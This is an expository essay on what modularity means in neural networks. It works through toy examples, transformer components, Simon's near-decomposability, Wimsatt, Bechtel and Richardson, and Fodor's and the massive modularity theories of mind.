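# Structural, functional and causal notions of modularity in neural networks

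## What counts as a part of a neural network

An artificial neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another through many simple arithmetic steps. A training procedure gradually adjusts the network's numerical settings until its outputs are close to the ones its developers want. The developers do not choose the internal organization that results, and often do not know what it is. Modularity is one hypothesis about that organization. It holds that the network consists of distinguishable parts with different functions, like the brakes and radio in a car.

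The word "modular" has no settled meaning. Sun and Guyon (2023), in *Modularity in Deep Learning*, surveyed its uses and adopted the weakest definition available, that a modular thing is one that breaks down into smaller things. Different fields may also require the modules to be autonomous, specialized, replaceable, reusable or combinable, though authors usually keep only one or two of these properties. A network can have one property and lack another, so the claim that a network is modular is hard to interpret unless its author names both the property and the parts.

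### A network with eight weights

Consider a network with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs. A unit is a single element that holds a number, and that number is its activation. A weight is the strength of a connection: the first unit's activation, multiplied by the weight, counts towards the activation of the second. Units at the same depth form a layer. In a fully connected layer every unit receives a connection from every unit in the layer before, so this network has four weights between inputs and hidden units and four more between hidden units and outputs. Let six of them be 1 and two of them −1, as follows:

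- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
- h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- y₁ = h₁ + h₂
- y₂ = h₁ − h₂

ReLU (rectified linear unit) leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Networks need a nonlinear function like this between layers, because two layers that only multiply and add are equivalent to a single layer.

With inputs 3 and 1, the hidden activations are 4 and 2, and the outputs are 6 and 2. The network doubles both inputs whenever x₁ is at least as large as both x₂ and −x₂, because then neither hidden unit is negative before ReLU. With inputs 1 and 3, the second hidden unit would be −2, so ReLU sets it to zero and the outputs are 4 and 4. On that input, the second unit and its outgoing weights have no effect on the outputs. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) start from this sort of observation in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. A network does not appear to use all of its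 parameters on every input, which is a first hint that it may have parts.

We can treat the two outputs as two jobs and test whether each hidden unit does one of them. The standard test is ablation, which removes a part's contribution by setting its activation to zero, to its average, or to its value on another input, while the rest of the network runs as before. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) defines the part's effect as a measure of the output on a normal run minus the same measure with the part held at its substitute value. Zero is a good enough substitute in our network of eight weights, but in other cases the choice can require care. To test units that matter for addition, *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) used activations from a nearly identical problem, such as 86 + 16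 in place of 86 + 15, which preserves whatever the two sums have in common.

Setting the first hidden unit to zero changes the outputs from 6 and 2 to 2 and −2. Setting only the second to zero changes them to 4 and 4. Each unit affects both outputs, so by this test neither unit is a module for either job.

A direction can also count as a part of the network. The two hidden activations, 4 and 2, mark a point on a plane whose axes are the two units, and a direction in that plane is a fixed combination of units. Both units rise together along one direction, and one rises as the other falls along another. The point (4, 2) is the sum of (3, 3) along the first direction and (1, −1) along the second. Removing the (3, 3) piece takes the first output to zero and leaves the second at 2. Removing the (1, −1) piece takes the second output to zero and leaves the first unchanged.

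| What the experimenter removes (inputs 3 and 1) | Output 1 | Output 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 2 |
| Hidden unit 1 | 2 | −2 |
| Hidden unit 2 | 4 | 4 |
| The direction in which both units rise together | 0 | 2 |
| The direction in which one rises as the other falls | 6 | 0 |
| The two weights leading into output 1 | 0 | 2 |

Every row describes the same network but a different partition, meaning a division of the network's parts into non-overlapping groups that together cover the whole. A module is a group that meets some stated criterion, so a claim about modularity always concerns a network together with a partition. The formal measures also depend on the partition. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) presents *Q*, a common score for how far connections stay inside groups, as a function of a partition that the researcher supplies, and a different partition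 of the same weights gives a different score.

The last row of the table shows that weights can also serve as parts. Sun and Guyon point out that a single weight is a smaller piece of a network than a unit. Bushnaq and colleagues break each layer's weight matrix into a sum of simple matrices, each of which responds to one direction in its input and produces one direction in its output. The second layer of the small network splits into two such pieces. One takes the sum of the hidden units to output 1, and the other takes their difference to output 2. In a large network, the pieces may outnumber the rows and columns of the original matrix, and several pieces may share the same weight, so they form a partition only in a loose sense.

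Just before the output, only multiplication and addition remain, so directions that separate two outputs exist unless one output is a multiple of the other. Keeping two jobs separate through many nonlinear layers is much harder. Still, something like the small network's behaviour does appear after real training. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, studied recurrent networks, which feed their own activations back in at each time step, trained on a set of laboratory tasks. In one type of network, they could not separate two unrelated tasks (responding opposite to a stimulus, and reporting the stronger of two stimuli) by removing groups of units, but they could by removing groups of directions. Their method also puts everything that belongs to neither task in a third group, so that the division covers the whole.

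### Parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, which have parts that the small network above lacks. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model turns each token into a list of numbers called its embedding. A series of blocks then processes these lists. Each block usually has an attention layer followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which is similar to the small network but larger.

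A layer in a transformer does not replace the list it receives. It adds to it. The running sum that results is the residual stream, and if h₀ is the embedding and δ₀, δ₁ and so on are the successive updates, the stream after update *s* is

h₀ + δ₀ + δ₁ + … + δₛ

Suppose the small network were one of the MLPs in a transformer. It would read 3 and 1 from the residual stream, compute 6 and 2, and add them back, so the next layer would read 9 and 3. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that every layer reads from and writes to. A single stream to which each layer adds its update is the usual design, but *Loopback Transformer* (2026) reviews newer designs that keep several streams in parallel or weight earlier updates by content instead of just summing them.

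Attention layers consist of attention heads, which move information from one token's stream to another's. A head computes how much each token should contribute, takes a small projection of those tokens' streams, and adds the result to the receiving token's stream. The heads in a layer run in parallel, and their results are summed. A head typically works with 64 or 128 dimensions, while the stream of a large model can have tens of thousands. Two heads can therefore write into separate subspaces (sets of directions) and not interact.

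This layout makes it harder to say what the parts are. Since everything passes through one shared sum, any layer can directly influence any later layer. Elhage and colleagues describe the strength of such a link with a "virtual weight", the product of one layer's output weights and another's input weights. The stream also has no preferred axes. Rotating it, and rotating every weight matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, so there is little reason to expect a single coordinate to have its own function. There is more reason to treat the individual hidden units of an MLP as parts, because ReLU and similar functions act on each unit separately.

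Mueller and colleagues discuss many candidates for the parts of a neural network: whole layers, the attention and MLP blocks inside them, single heads, single units, groups of units, and subspaces that do not line up with units. Researchers can find groups of units without fitting anything extra to the model, although *n* units already make 2ⁿ possible groups. Subspaces offer more freedom, but finding them requires an additional tool, such as a trained classifier.

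Single units, attention heads and layers have not worked especially well as the parts of a neural network, though they are the obvious candidates. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, reports that single units and heads often respond to several unrelated things, and that some representations seem to span more than one layer. More recently, in a small language model of 67 million parameters, Bushnaq and colleagues found pieces of the attention weights that had specific, describable roles and typically spanned several heads.

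### Three questions

Choosing a partition still leaves open what to ask of it. People who call a network modular may be answering any of three questions.

- **Which parts are wired together?** Structural modularity is the degree to which the graph of weights divides into groups with strong connections inside and weak connections between them. Scores such as *Q* and the normalized cut, or n-cut, measure it from the weights alone.
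- **Which parts do which job?** Functional modularity is the degree to which different parts specialize in different tasks or sub-tasks. Measuring it means running the network and watching what its parts do.
- **Which parts can be altered alone?** Causal separability is the degree to which altering one part changes that part's own function and leaves the functions of the others intact. Measuring it takes an intervention, such as ablation.

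Researchers sometimes measure structural and functional modularity separately in the same experiment. *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* (2025) computes *Q* for a recurrent network once from its weights and once from a table of functional relations, like those neuroscientists use to study which brain areas are active together.

A kitchen tap shows that physical structure and function can give different answers about what counts as a part. Foley, Puik and Cochran (2017), in *The Faucet Reloaded*, discuss the tap as a standard classroom example in engineering design. It has two jobs, controlling the water's flow and its temperature. In a tap with two handles, the hot and cold valves sit on separate pipes that meet near the spout. The valves are physically separate parts, but they don't divide the two jobs between them, because opening the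 hot valve raises both flow and temperature, and neither handle changes the temperature alone.

A lever tap is nearly the opposite case. One stem moves both valves, so the mechanism hardly divides into parts, but its functions are clearly divided, since lifting the lever sets the flow and turning it sets the temperature. Foley measured the water temperature at a kitchen tap to test whether the flow can be changed alone. With the lever at its middle temperature setting, the water came out at 30.5 °C at low flow, 37.4 °C at medium flow and 41.0 °C at full flow. At the coldest and hottest settings, the flow made almost no difference to the temperature. The two functions can therefore be altered separately at some settings but not at others.

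The tap and the small network are built alike. The valves correspond to the hidden units, flow is roughly their sum, temperature depends on the balance between them, and the lever's two movements are the two directions in the table. The answers depend on which jobs are listed. If the jobs were supplying hot water and supplying cold water, the two-handled tap would pass on all three counts.

Much of the practical interest in neural networks' inner workings depends on what counts as a part. Sharkey and colleagues describe reverse engineering as a process that begins by breaking the network into simpler parts. They hope it will let people monitor AI systems for dangerous reasoning, edit them, and predict how they will act in new situations. Bushnaq and colleagues assume some modularity because a network without it could not be decomposed into separable functional units. A bad choice of parts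 can make the analysis fail. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) gives the example of a researcher who studies single units in a network that stores its information in subspaces that span multiple units.

These aims require different kinds of modularity. Explaining a network part by part requires parts with describable jobs. Correcting one mistaken belief, or removing one dangerous skill, requires causal separability, which a tidy division of labour does not guarantee, as Foley's example of the lever tap shows. Neither aim strictly requires structural modularity, but it would be convenient, because a researcher could look for it without running the network. Sun and Guyon hold that editing one sub-task is impossible where the task does not split into separate sub-tasks. That seems too strong if they mean a clean split, because separability and the damage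 an edit does elsewhere both come in degrees.

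## Simon's near-decomposability

The tap and the eight-weight network show that wiring, division of labour and separability do not always occur together. The expectation that they do owes a great deal to the economist Herbert Simon. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) asked what complex systems as different as cells, firms and books have in common. Simon called a system complex if it has many parts that interact in ways that are not simple, so that working out the behaviour of the whole from the parts is hard in practice, even if possible in principle. Simon argued that such systems are usually hierarchies, meaning that they consist of subsystems that have subsystems of their own, whether or not any part controls another.

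### The watchmakers

Simon used a parable to explain why hierarchies are common. Two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, make watches of about 1,000 parts each, and phone calls keep interrupting them. Tempus's unfinished watch falls apart every time, and he eventually loses his shop. Hora prospers because he builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger one, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch, so an interruption undoes only the subassembly he is working on.

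Suppose the chance of an interruption is one in a hundred for each part added. Simon calculated that Tempus would finish about 44 of every million watches he starts and lose an average of 100 parts' work at each interruption. Hora has to complete 111 assemblies per watch, but he finishes nine out of ten at the first attempt and loses only about five parts' work at each interruption. From these figures, Simon estimated that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long to make a watch. This is roughly twice too high, because it counts five parts for each of Hora's attempts when most attempts run to the full ten. Including the work lost to interruptions, Tempus can expect to fit about 2.3 million parts per finished watch and Hora about 1,170, a ratio of about 2,000, which still supports Simon's conclusion.

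Simon concluded that complex forms evolve from simple ones much faster when there are stable forms in between, so among possible complex systems, hierarchies are the ones that have had time to appear. He did not take the numbers literally, and he mentioned large systems that are not obviously hierarchical, such as nylon, whose molecules are long chains of identical units.

This argument probably does not carry over to neural networks. All the weights are present from the start, and training adjusts them together rather than assembling the network from parts. A half-trained network also keeps its progress when training stops.

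Another of Simon's examples, a safe with ten dials of a hundred settings each, is closer to how networks are trained. A burglar trying combinations blindly would need about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks at its correct setting, the burglar can solve the dials one at a time, in about 500 attempts. The gradient gives training something like these clicks. It is computed at each step and lists how a small change in each weight would change the network's error, so every weight gets its own signal whether or not the network has modules. This signal is less informative than a click because it holds only for small changes. Still, because of it, a lack of stable subassemblies doesn't keep training from producing a network in the way that it keeps Tempus from finishing a watch.

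### Two rooms with two cubicles each

Simon's other argument is about how a hierarchy behaves once it exists, however it came about. A system is nearly decomposable if its subsystems interact weakly compared with the interactions inside them. Ando and Simon (1961) had worked out the mathematics the year before in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*, with economies in mind. Simon reduced the theory to two propositions. In the short run, each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others. In the long run, each depends on the others only in an aggregate way, so their internal details do not matter.

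The standard illustration is a building with perfectly insulated outside walls. Good insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, after several hours each room has a single temperature, but the rooms still differ. After several days the whole building is at one temperature.

A simple example is a building with two rooms, A and B, each containing two cubicles. Each entry in the table below is the coupling between two cubicles, meaning how many degrees per hour heat flow changes one cubicle's temperature for each degree of difference between them.

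| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A1** | – | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| **A2** | 1 | – | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| **B1** | 0.01 | 0.01 | – | 1 |
| **B2** | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | – |

The large numbers lie in square blocks along the diagonal. If the small numbers were zero, the matrix would be block-diagonal and the rooms would be two unrelated systems. Shpak, Stadler and colleagues, in *Simon-Ando Decomposability and Fitness Landscapes*, write the general case as

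A = A* + εC

where A* is block-diagonal, C is any matrix of the same size, and ε is a small number.

The temperature of cubicle A1 changes at the rate

(A2 − A1) + 0.01(B1 − A1) + 0.01(B2 − A1)

Subtracting the matching expression for A2 shows that the difference between the two cubicles shrinks at a rate of 2.02 times its current size, so it halves about every 21 minutes. Averaging over each room and subtracting one average from the other shows that the difference between the rooms shrinks at a rate of 0.04 times its current size, so it halves about every 17 hours, some fifty times slower.

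| Hours | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28.0 | 20.0 | 18.0 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 24.4 | 23.3 | 16.4 | 15.9 |
| 4 | 23.4 | 23.4 | 16.6 | 16.6 |
| 25 | 21.5 | 21.5 | 18.5 | 18.5 |
| 100 | 20.1 | 20.1 | 19.9 | 19.9 |

We can predict the temperatures in room A quite well for the first hour without considering room B. If room A were isolated, its cubicles would be at 24.5 and 23.5 degrees after an hour, within 0.2 degrees of the true values. After 25 hours, a prediction that ignores room B would be off by 2.5 degrees.

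The long-run proposition holds too. If B1 and B2 had started at 32 and 0 degrees instead of 18 and 14, the temperatures in room A would have been the same, because the average of B1 and B2 is the same. In this building the proposition is exact from the first minute, because every cubicle in A has equal links to both cubicles in B. If heat could cross only between A2 and B1, B1's own temperature would matter at first. Within a few hours B1 and B2 would be nearly equal, and room B's average would be enough to predict its effect on room A.

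The general theorem rests on the same pattern of rates, which are the matrix's eigenvalues apart from their sign. Two isolated rooms have four rates of change. The differences inside the rooms have rates 2 and 2, and the rooms' averages, which stay constant, have rates 0 and 0. Adding the weak links changes these to 2.02, 2.02, 0.04 and 0. If the added links are weak enough, the rates change only slightly, so the fast rates stay well above the slow ones.

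Shpak and colleagues separate two properties that Simon's propositions do not distinguish. A system is decomposable while its parts behave independently, and aggregable when one number per part is enough to describe it. In the first hour the building is decomposable but not aggregable, because one thermometer per room would not describe the room accurately. At about four hours it is roughly both. By 25 hours it is only aggregable, because one thermometer per room is enough but predicting either room's temperature requires knowing the other's.

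### How weak the links must be

No fixed threshold determines whether a system is nearly decomposable. In *Stochastic Data Clustering*, Meyer and Wessell (2010) measure how close a matrix is to falling into two blocks by dividing the sum of the entries outside the blocks by the sum of all entries. They treat this ratio as meaningful only in comparison with other matrices or other ways of dividing the same matrix. For the two-room building, the ratio is about 2%. In *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems*, Courtois (1975) derived how the accuracy of the approximation depends on the maximum degree of coupling between the groups and on properties of the groups themselves.

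The size of a single link can mislead, because weak links add up. In a building with a hundred rooms of two cubicles each, suppose the coupling is still 1 within a room and 0.01 between any two cubicles in different rooms. Each cubicle now has one strong link and 198 weak links with a combined strength of 1.98. Differences within a room decay at a rate of 3.98 and differences between rooms at 2.00, so the first decay only about twice as fast as the second, and about two thirds of all the coupling is between rooms. Weak connections could easily add up in the same way in a layer with thousands of units.

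The modules one finds also depend on where one draws the line between strong and weak links. In Simon's example from chemistry, covalent bonds have energies of around 80 to 100 kilocalories per mole and hydrogen bonds around 10. If a chemist counts only bonds of covalent strength as strong, the system divides into molecules. *Near decomposability of complex networks based on Simon's theory of complexity architecture* (2025) turns this into a general method, on the grounds that the matrix of a real complex system rarely has clean blocks. It sorts the links by order of magnitude and looks for blocks separately at each level. Chemical bonds suit this method well because their strengths fall into distinct classes. If a trained network's weights are spread smoothly from small to large, any cutoff between levels would be arbitrary.

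The same groups can be nearly decomposable under one process and not under another. Shpak and colleagues applied the criteria for near-decomposability to evolving populations, treating groups of similar genotypes as the subsystems. When populations changed only through sufficiently rare single mutations, a wide range of cases met the criteria. The criteria were hard to meet under recombination, which shuffles the genes of two parents and can produce a distant genotype in one step.

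### From weak links to separate functions

Simon's model connects the three kinds of modularity. The blocks in the matrix describe its structure. Suppose someone switches on a heater in cubicle A1 and quickly raises the temperature there by ten degrees. An hour later, A2 is 4.2 degrees warmer than it would have been, and the cubicles in room B are 0.1 degrees warmer. The weak links between the rooms make them causally separable, but only temporarily. After 100 hours, every cubicle is about 2.5 degrees warmer and the rooms are no longer separable.

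This near-independence lets people study a part by itself. Ando and Simon offered the theorem to justify economists' habit of analysing one market while ignoring its weak links to the rest of the economy. An interpretability researcher who studies one component of a language model and ignores the others needs a similar justification.

The inference from causal to functional modularity is weaker. Rooms that behave independently can have different functions, but the matrix doesn't determine those functions, and two almost unconnected rooms might have the same one. Network neuroscience, which studies the brain as a graph of connected regions, relies on the whole chain of inference from structure to causal independence to function. Betzel (2020), in *Network neuroscience and the connectomics revolution*, reasons that modules with few outside connections are nearly autonomous, that this enables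 them to develop specialized functions, and that damage to one therefore affects only the functions it supports. Betzel is right to say only that autonomy enables specialization. The conclusion about damage also assumes a short timescale, since the heater's warmth did eventually reach the other room.

### Premises that fail in a trained network

**Linearity.** In the building, heat flow is proportional to the difference in temperature, and the walls conduct equally well on hot and cold days, so one matrix describes the system in every state. The eight-weight network needs more than one matrix, because ReLU sets its second hidden unit to zero on some inputs but not others. Attention is even further from linear, because the strength of the links between tokens depends on the input. A matrix can still approximate the network near a given input, but the matrix will differ from input to input,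 and its blocks may differ too.

Shpak and colleagues state that their decomposability criteria hold only for linear systems. However, Fisher (1963), in *Decomposability, Near Decomposability, and Balanced Price Change under Constant Returns to Scale*, showed that similar results hold for the long-run behaviour of one kind of nonlinear system, an economic model of prices. This offers some encouragement, but a model of prices settling into balanced change is very different from a language model predicting the next word.

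**Timescales.** Each room reaches its own equilibrium because heat passes back and forth between its cubicles many times before much of it leaks through the room's walls. A feedforward network runs each layer once, from input to output, so signals don't pass back and forth in this way. Each layer also has its own weights, so the network doesn't apply the same matrix repeatedly. Recurrent networks come closer to Simon's case because they apply the same weights at every time step.

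Depth is the closest equivalent to elapsed time in an ordinary network, and deep networks may extend beyond Simon's short run. In a purely linear network with two groups of activations, suppose every layer passes on 99% of each group's signal and mixes in 1% of the other's. About 5% of each group's signal then comes from the other group after five layers, and about 32% after fifty. Groups that look almost separate in any one layer can therefore mix substantially across the whole network.

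**Link strength as influence.** A coupling of 0.01 between two cubicles directly measures how much one affects the other, but the effect of a weight of 0.01 also depends on how large the incoming activation is and on what later layers do with the result. In the eight-weight network, multiplying both weights into the first hidden unit by 100 and dividing both weights out of it by 100 leaves the outputs the same for every input. Since ReLU only cuts off negative values, the unit's activation becomes 100 times larger, and the smaller outgoing weights cancel the increase.

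Heat flow also differs from a neural network in that it only reduces differences, while a network's layers can enlarge them. A faint signal through a weak link may therefore dominate the output a few layers later. A narrow link can also carry the one bit that another part's answer depends on.

The last of these three failures most weakens the inference from structural modularity to causal separability. Nonlinearity and the lack of repetition make the theorem inapplicable as it stands, though something like it might still hold. But if link strength does not measure influence, the blocks in the weight matrix may not correspond to causally separable parts of the network.

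### Systems that resist decomposition

Philosophers of biology worried about decomposing living things long before anyone tried to decompose large neural networks. Wimsatt (1974), in *Complexity and Organization*, began from Simon's remark that someone who believes in reducing wholes to parts in principle may have to be a "pragmatic holist" in practice. Philosophers had tended to dismiss the practical difficulty, but Wimsatt thought it deserved attention.

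Wimsatt calls a system descriptively complex when different ways of describing it divide it into parts with different boundaries. He calls it interactionally complex when causes cross those boundaries, so that no single description is enough to explain what happens. The two-handled tap is a mild case, since a plumber's division into hot and cold valves cuts across a user's division into flow and temperature. A network is in the same position when its clusters of weights, its units with recognizable functions and its separately removable directions are three different sets of things.

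Wimsatt's *Function, Organization, and Selection* describes how natural selection adjusts an organism's parts to one another by reducing harmful interactions. Strong interactions need not be harmful, so selection can leave parts closely dependent on each other as long as they work well together. Training seems similar, because it adjusts all the weights to reduce one shared error and doesn't penalize close dependence between parts unless the developers add a penalty for it.

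*Discovering Complexity* (Bechtel and Richardson, 1993) describes two strategies that biologists in several fields use to arrive at explanations. Decomposition attempts to distinguish a system's functional and structural components, and localization assigns particular functions to particular structures. A researcher who lists the steps of an arithmetic problem is decomposing the task. If the researcher then claims that a certain attention head performs the carrying step, that is localization. Bechtel and Richardson treat both strategies as useful heuristics that sometimes fail, because both assume that nature is largely decomposable and hierarchical.

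The assumption is disputed in biochemistry, for example. The thesis *Decomposing complexity* examines how far biochemists are justified in explaining a pathway's behaviour over time by studying its parts in isolation. One challenge it takes from Bechtel and Richardson is that pathways lack the modular structure this strategy needs.

Silberstein and Chemero go further in *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences*, arguing that systems neuroscience already has explanations that use neither localization nor decomposition. In their view, either the notion of mechanistic explanation must be broadened to include these, or some explanations are not mechanistic. This matters for neural networks because a network might still be explainable when a search for modules fails, though the explanation probably would not tell an engineer which part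 to remove.

### What a defender of Simon can reply

A defender can reply that Simon's claim was limited. He said that "vanishingly few" of all thinkable systems are nearly decomposable, and that the systems found in nature are a special selection. A network that lacks the property therefore falls outside the theory's scope and doesn't refute it. This is fair, but it gives up any general reason to expect modules in networks, especially if the watchmaker argument does not apply to training.

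A more ambitious reply is that critics have looked at the wrong variables. The second layer of the eight-weight network has four equally strong weights, so its units don't form blocks. But the layer separates perfectly when it is described by the sum and difference of the hidden units instead. However, every matrix splits into separate channels if we can freely choose directions for both its inputs and its outputs. Finding such a split in a single layer is therefore a discovery only if the same directions also work in other layers and on other inputs.

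The defender might also build the matrix from measured effects instead of weights, by altering each part in turn and recording how much the others change. This answers the objection about link strength, but it gives up much of the appeal of Simon's model, which was the prospect of inferring separability from the wiring. The blocks in such a matrix describe causal separability that has already been measured, so they no longer predict it.

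Transformers pose a special problem for near-decomposability because of the residual stream. Simon met a similar problem in economics, where a table of the flows of goods between industries is nearly decomposable except for household consumption, which has strong links to almost everything. He made an exception for consumption and kept the rest of the analysis. The same exception for the residual stream would cover most of the system, since the stream carries nearly all the traffic between components. The useful question is then which components share which subspaces of the stream.

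Simon suggested that if there are important complex systems that are not hierarchic, they may largely escape our notice, because following all their interactions would exceed our memory and powers of calculation. He did not try to settle whether we can understand the world because it is hierarchic, or whether it only looks hierarchic because we miss the parts that are not. Anyone who finds modules in a neural network faces the same doubt. But a researcher can ablate everything outside the proposed modules and measure how much of the network's behaviour remains, a test that is rarely possible in a cell or an economy.

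## Fodor's modules and massive modularity

People were arguing about how to divide the mind into parts long before Simon. One tradition divides it by type of process, with a single memory and a single power of judgement that work on every subject. Franz Joseph Gall, the founder of phrenology, divided it by subject instead, so that language, for instance, had its own faculty. The philosopher Jerry Fodor revived Gall's type of division in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). He called the all-purpose faculties horizontal and the single-subject ones vertical, and presented modules as a kind of vertical faculty. Researchers who look for modules in neural networks still borrow from this book.

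### Nine marks of a module

Rather than define "module", Fodor described a cluster of features that tend to occur together, and called a system modular if it has them "to some interesting extent". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) lists nine such features. The right-hand column of the table below gives the kind of property each one is.

| Mark | What it requires | Kind of property |
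|---|---|---|
| Domain specificity | The system handles a narrow class of inputs, such as faces or sentences | Functional |
| Information encapsulation | It can draw on little beyond its inputs and its own store of information | Information flow, inwards |
| Limited central access | Its intermediate steps are not open to consciousness | Information flow, outwards |
| Characteristic breakdown | Damage can impair it and leave other systems working | Causal |
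| Fixed neural architecture | It has dedicated circuits in the brain | Structural |
| Mandatory operation | It runs whenever its input appears, so English speakers cannot hear English as mere noise | Control |
| Speed | It finishes within about half a second | Performance |
| Shallow output | Its results are cheap to compute and not very specific: "dog", but not "proton" | Performance |
| Characteristic development | It matures on a regular schedule, as speech does in children | Origin |

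Only three of Fodor's nine features of modules correspond directly to functional modularity, causal separability and structural modularity. Some of the others, such as mandatory operation and speed, are of little use for neural networks. Every layer of an ordinary feedforward network runs whenever an input arrives and takes a fixed number of steps, so these two features do not distinguish one part from another.

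In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) adapted Fodor's list for artificial networks. They kept domain specificity and encapsulation, and added that a module should perform only part of a larger function and that impairing one module should not affect another. They connected domain specificity with recordings of activity, and the independence of impairments with studies of damage. Using only one of these methods therefore tests only part of what Fodor meant.

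### Why encapsulation comes first

Fodor gave encapsulation more weight than any other mark of modularity. *Precis of The Modularity of Mind* (Fodor, 1985) begins its explanation of encapsulation with the blink reflex. If an old friend jabs a finger towards your eye, you blink even if you are certain that this friend would never hurt you, because the reflex has no access to that belief. A chess move, by contrast, can depend on anything the player knows or wants.

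On Fodor's account, perception resembles both thinking and reflexes. Like thinking, it involves inference, because the light that reaches the eye isn't enough to determine what is out there. Like a reflex, it ignores much of what the person knows. His shortest argument for this uses the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because the arrowheads at their ends point in opposite directions. People who measure the lines become convinced that they are equal, but the lines still look unequal.

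People sometimes infer too much from the illusion. Fodor considered whether perception has access to no background information, some, or everything the person knows. The need for inference rules out the first option, and the persistence of illusions counts against the third. That leaves a module as "a special-purpose computer with a proprietary database", but the illusion doesn't establish how large the database is.

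Encapsulation also helps explain other marks of modularity. A system that uses little information can work quickly and with little computation, and one that has no access to a person's wishes will run whether or not the person wants it to. An animal that saw what it hoped to see would not survive long, so encapsulation has an evolutionary rationale as well.

Fodor set three conditions for a counterexample. The information must come from outside the module, it must change perception rather than a later judgement, and it must affect the system that normally does the work, not a backup for poor conditions. Some apparent counterexamples do not meet these conditions. People who threw a heavy ball at a target judged it to be farther away than people who threw a light one, but in a follow-up study that asked only how far away the target looked, throwing effort made no difference.

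Speech perception is harder for Fodor to explain. Listeners who hear "The *eel is on the axle", with the first sound of the noun missing, fill in "wheel". When "orange" replaces "axle", they fill in "peel". A built-in dictionary cannot explain the difference, because both are English words. Fodor could still invoke his third condition and attribute the effect to a backup system that handles damaged speech, but that claim would need separate evidence.

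In the McGurk effect, people who watch a mouth form "ga" while a recording plays "ba" hear "da". Vision seems to influence hearing, but a defender of encapsulation can answer that one speech module takes in both sights and sounds. The same answer works less well for the double flash illusion, in which people see one flash as two if two beeps accompany it, because a single module for flashes and beeps isn't plausible. The answer about speech is legitimate, but it preserves encapsulation by redrawing the module's boundary. Encapsulation, like *Q*, therefore depends on how the system is divided into modules.

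The anthropologist Clark Barrett and the psychologist Robert Kurzban raise a related difficulty in *Modularity in Cognition* (2006). They point out that the difference between domain specificity and encapsulation depends on thinking of a module as a pipe. Domain specificity concerns what enters at the mouth, and encapsulation concerns what can get in through the walls. If every influence counts as an input, the difference disappears. This is a practical problem for neural networks because every influence on a unit arrives in the same form, so researchers have to decide which influences are inputs and which violate encapsulation.

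Encapsulation is also different from causal separability. Suppose one part of a network detects edges in an image and a second part classifies the object using only those edges. The second part is encapsulated, yet ablating the first ruins its classifications. Conversely, a part just before the output may use information from every earlier part, which means it isn't encapsulated, but an experimenter could still remove it without disturbing any other part.

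### Why Fodor thought reasoning could not be modular

Fodor limited modules to perception and language. He argued that forming beliefs requires a different sort of system, for two reasons drawn from how scientists weigh evidence. First, any fact may be relevant to any belief. A doctor wondering why a patient is tired may need to know about thyroid glands, the patient's new job and the date the clocks changed. Second, how well a belief is supported depends on the whole body of beliefs around it, for instance on which explanation keeps that body simplest. An encapsulated system cannot form beliefs this way because it lacks access to most of what the person knows, so if modules must be encapsulated, the system that forms beliefs is not a module.

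As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, the argument requires only that reasoning draw on a fairly wide range of information. This is hard to deny, even if everyday thinking is too hasty for the analogy with science to be close. Most of Fodor's opponents instead denied that modules must be encapsulated, which is a more promising reply.

Fodor found his conclusion depressing because he thought successful science depends on finding subsystems that behave in isolation much as they do in place, which is close to what Simon meant by near-decomposability. Modules meet that condition but general reasoning does not, so he expected psychologists to make little progress on thought. Interpretability researchers have reason to worry about the same problem, since the abilities of a language model that people most want to understand may be the least modular.

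### The case for massive modularity

Massive modularity is the thesis that reasoning, planning and decision-making are modular too. Its supporters disagree about how much of the mind is modular. Sperber's *In Defense of Massive Modularity* (2001) describes his earlier proposal as an "extremist thesis", while the philosopher Peter Carruthers has argued that the mind is massively "but by no means wholly" modular.

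The psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby argued from evolution in 1992:

1. The human mind is a product of natural selection.
2. To survive and reproduce, human ancestors had to solve certain problems again and again, such as finding food, shelter and mates.
3. Modular systems solve such problems faster, more efficiently and more reliably than non-modular ones.
4. So natural selection probably produced a massively modular mind.

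Most of the dispute is about the third premise. One argument for it is that a specialized device can have information about its problem built in, so it doesn't have to search through endless possible interpretations. The philosopher Richard Samuels objected that a few general-purpose devices with a library of specialized programs might do equally well. The specialization would then be in what the mind stores, not in separate machinery.

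Cosmides also had experimental evidence from the Wason selection task. Participants see some cards and a rule of the form "if p then q", and choose which cards to turn over to check whether anyone has broken the rule. In a version by Gigerenzer and Hug, the rule was that anyone who has worked for 15 years receives a pension. Participants tended to look for employers who had withheld a pension if they imagined themselves as workers, and for people with a pension they hadn't earned if they imagined themselves as employers. The rule was the same for both groups, so formal logic alone does not explain the difference. Cosmides proposed that people have a specialized mechanism for detecting cheats.

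This is evidence of functional specialization, but the causal evidence is weaker. The philosopher Jesse Prinz noted that people who have trouble reasoning about social exchange also have other social impairments, so there seems to be no damage that removes cheat detection alone. Setting aside what such patterns of damage can prove, cheat detection looks like a module in the functional sense but not in the causal sense.

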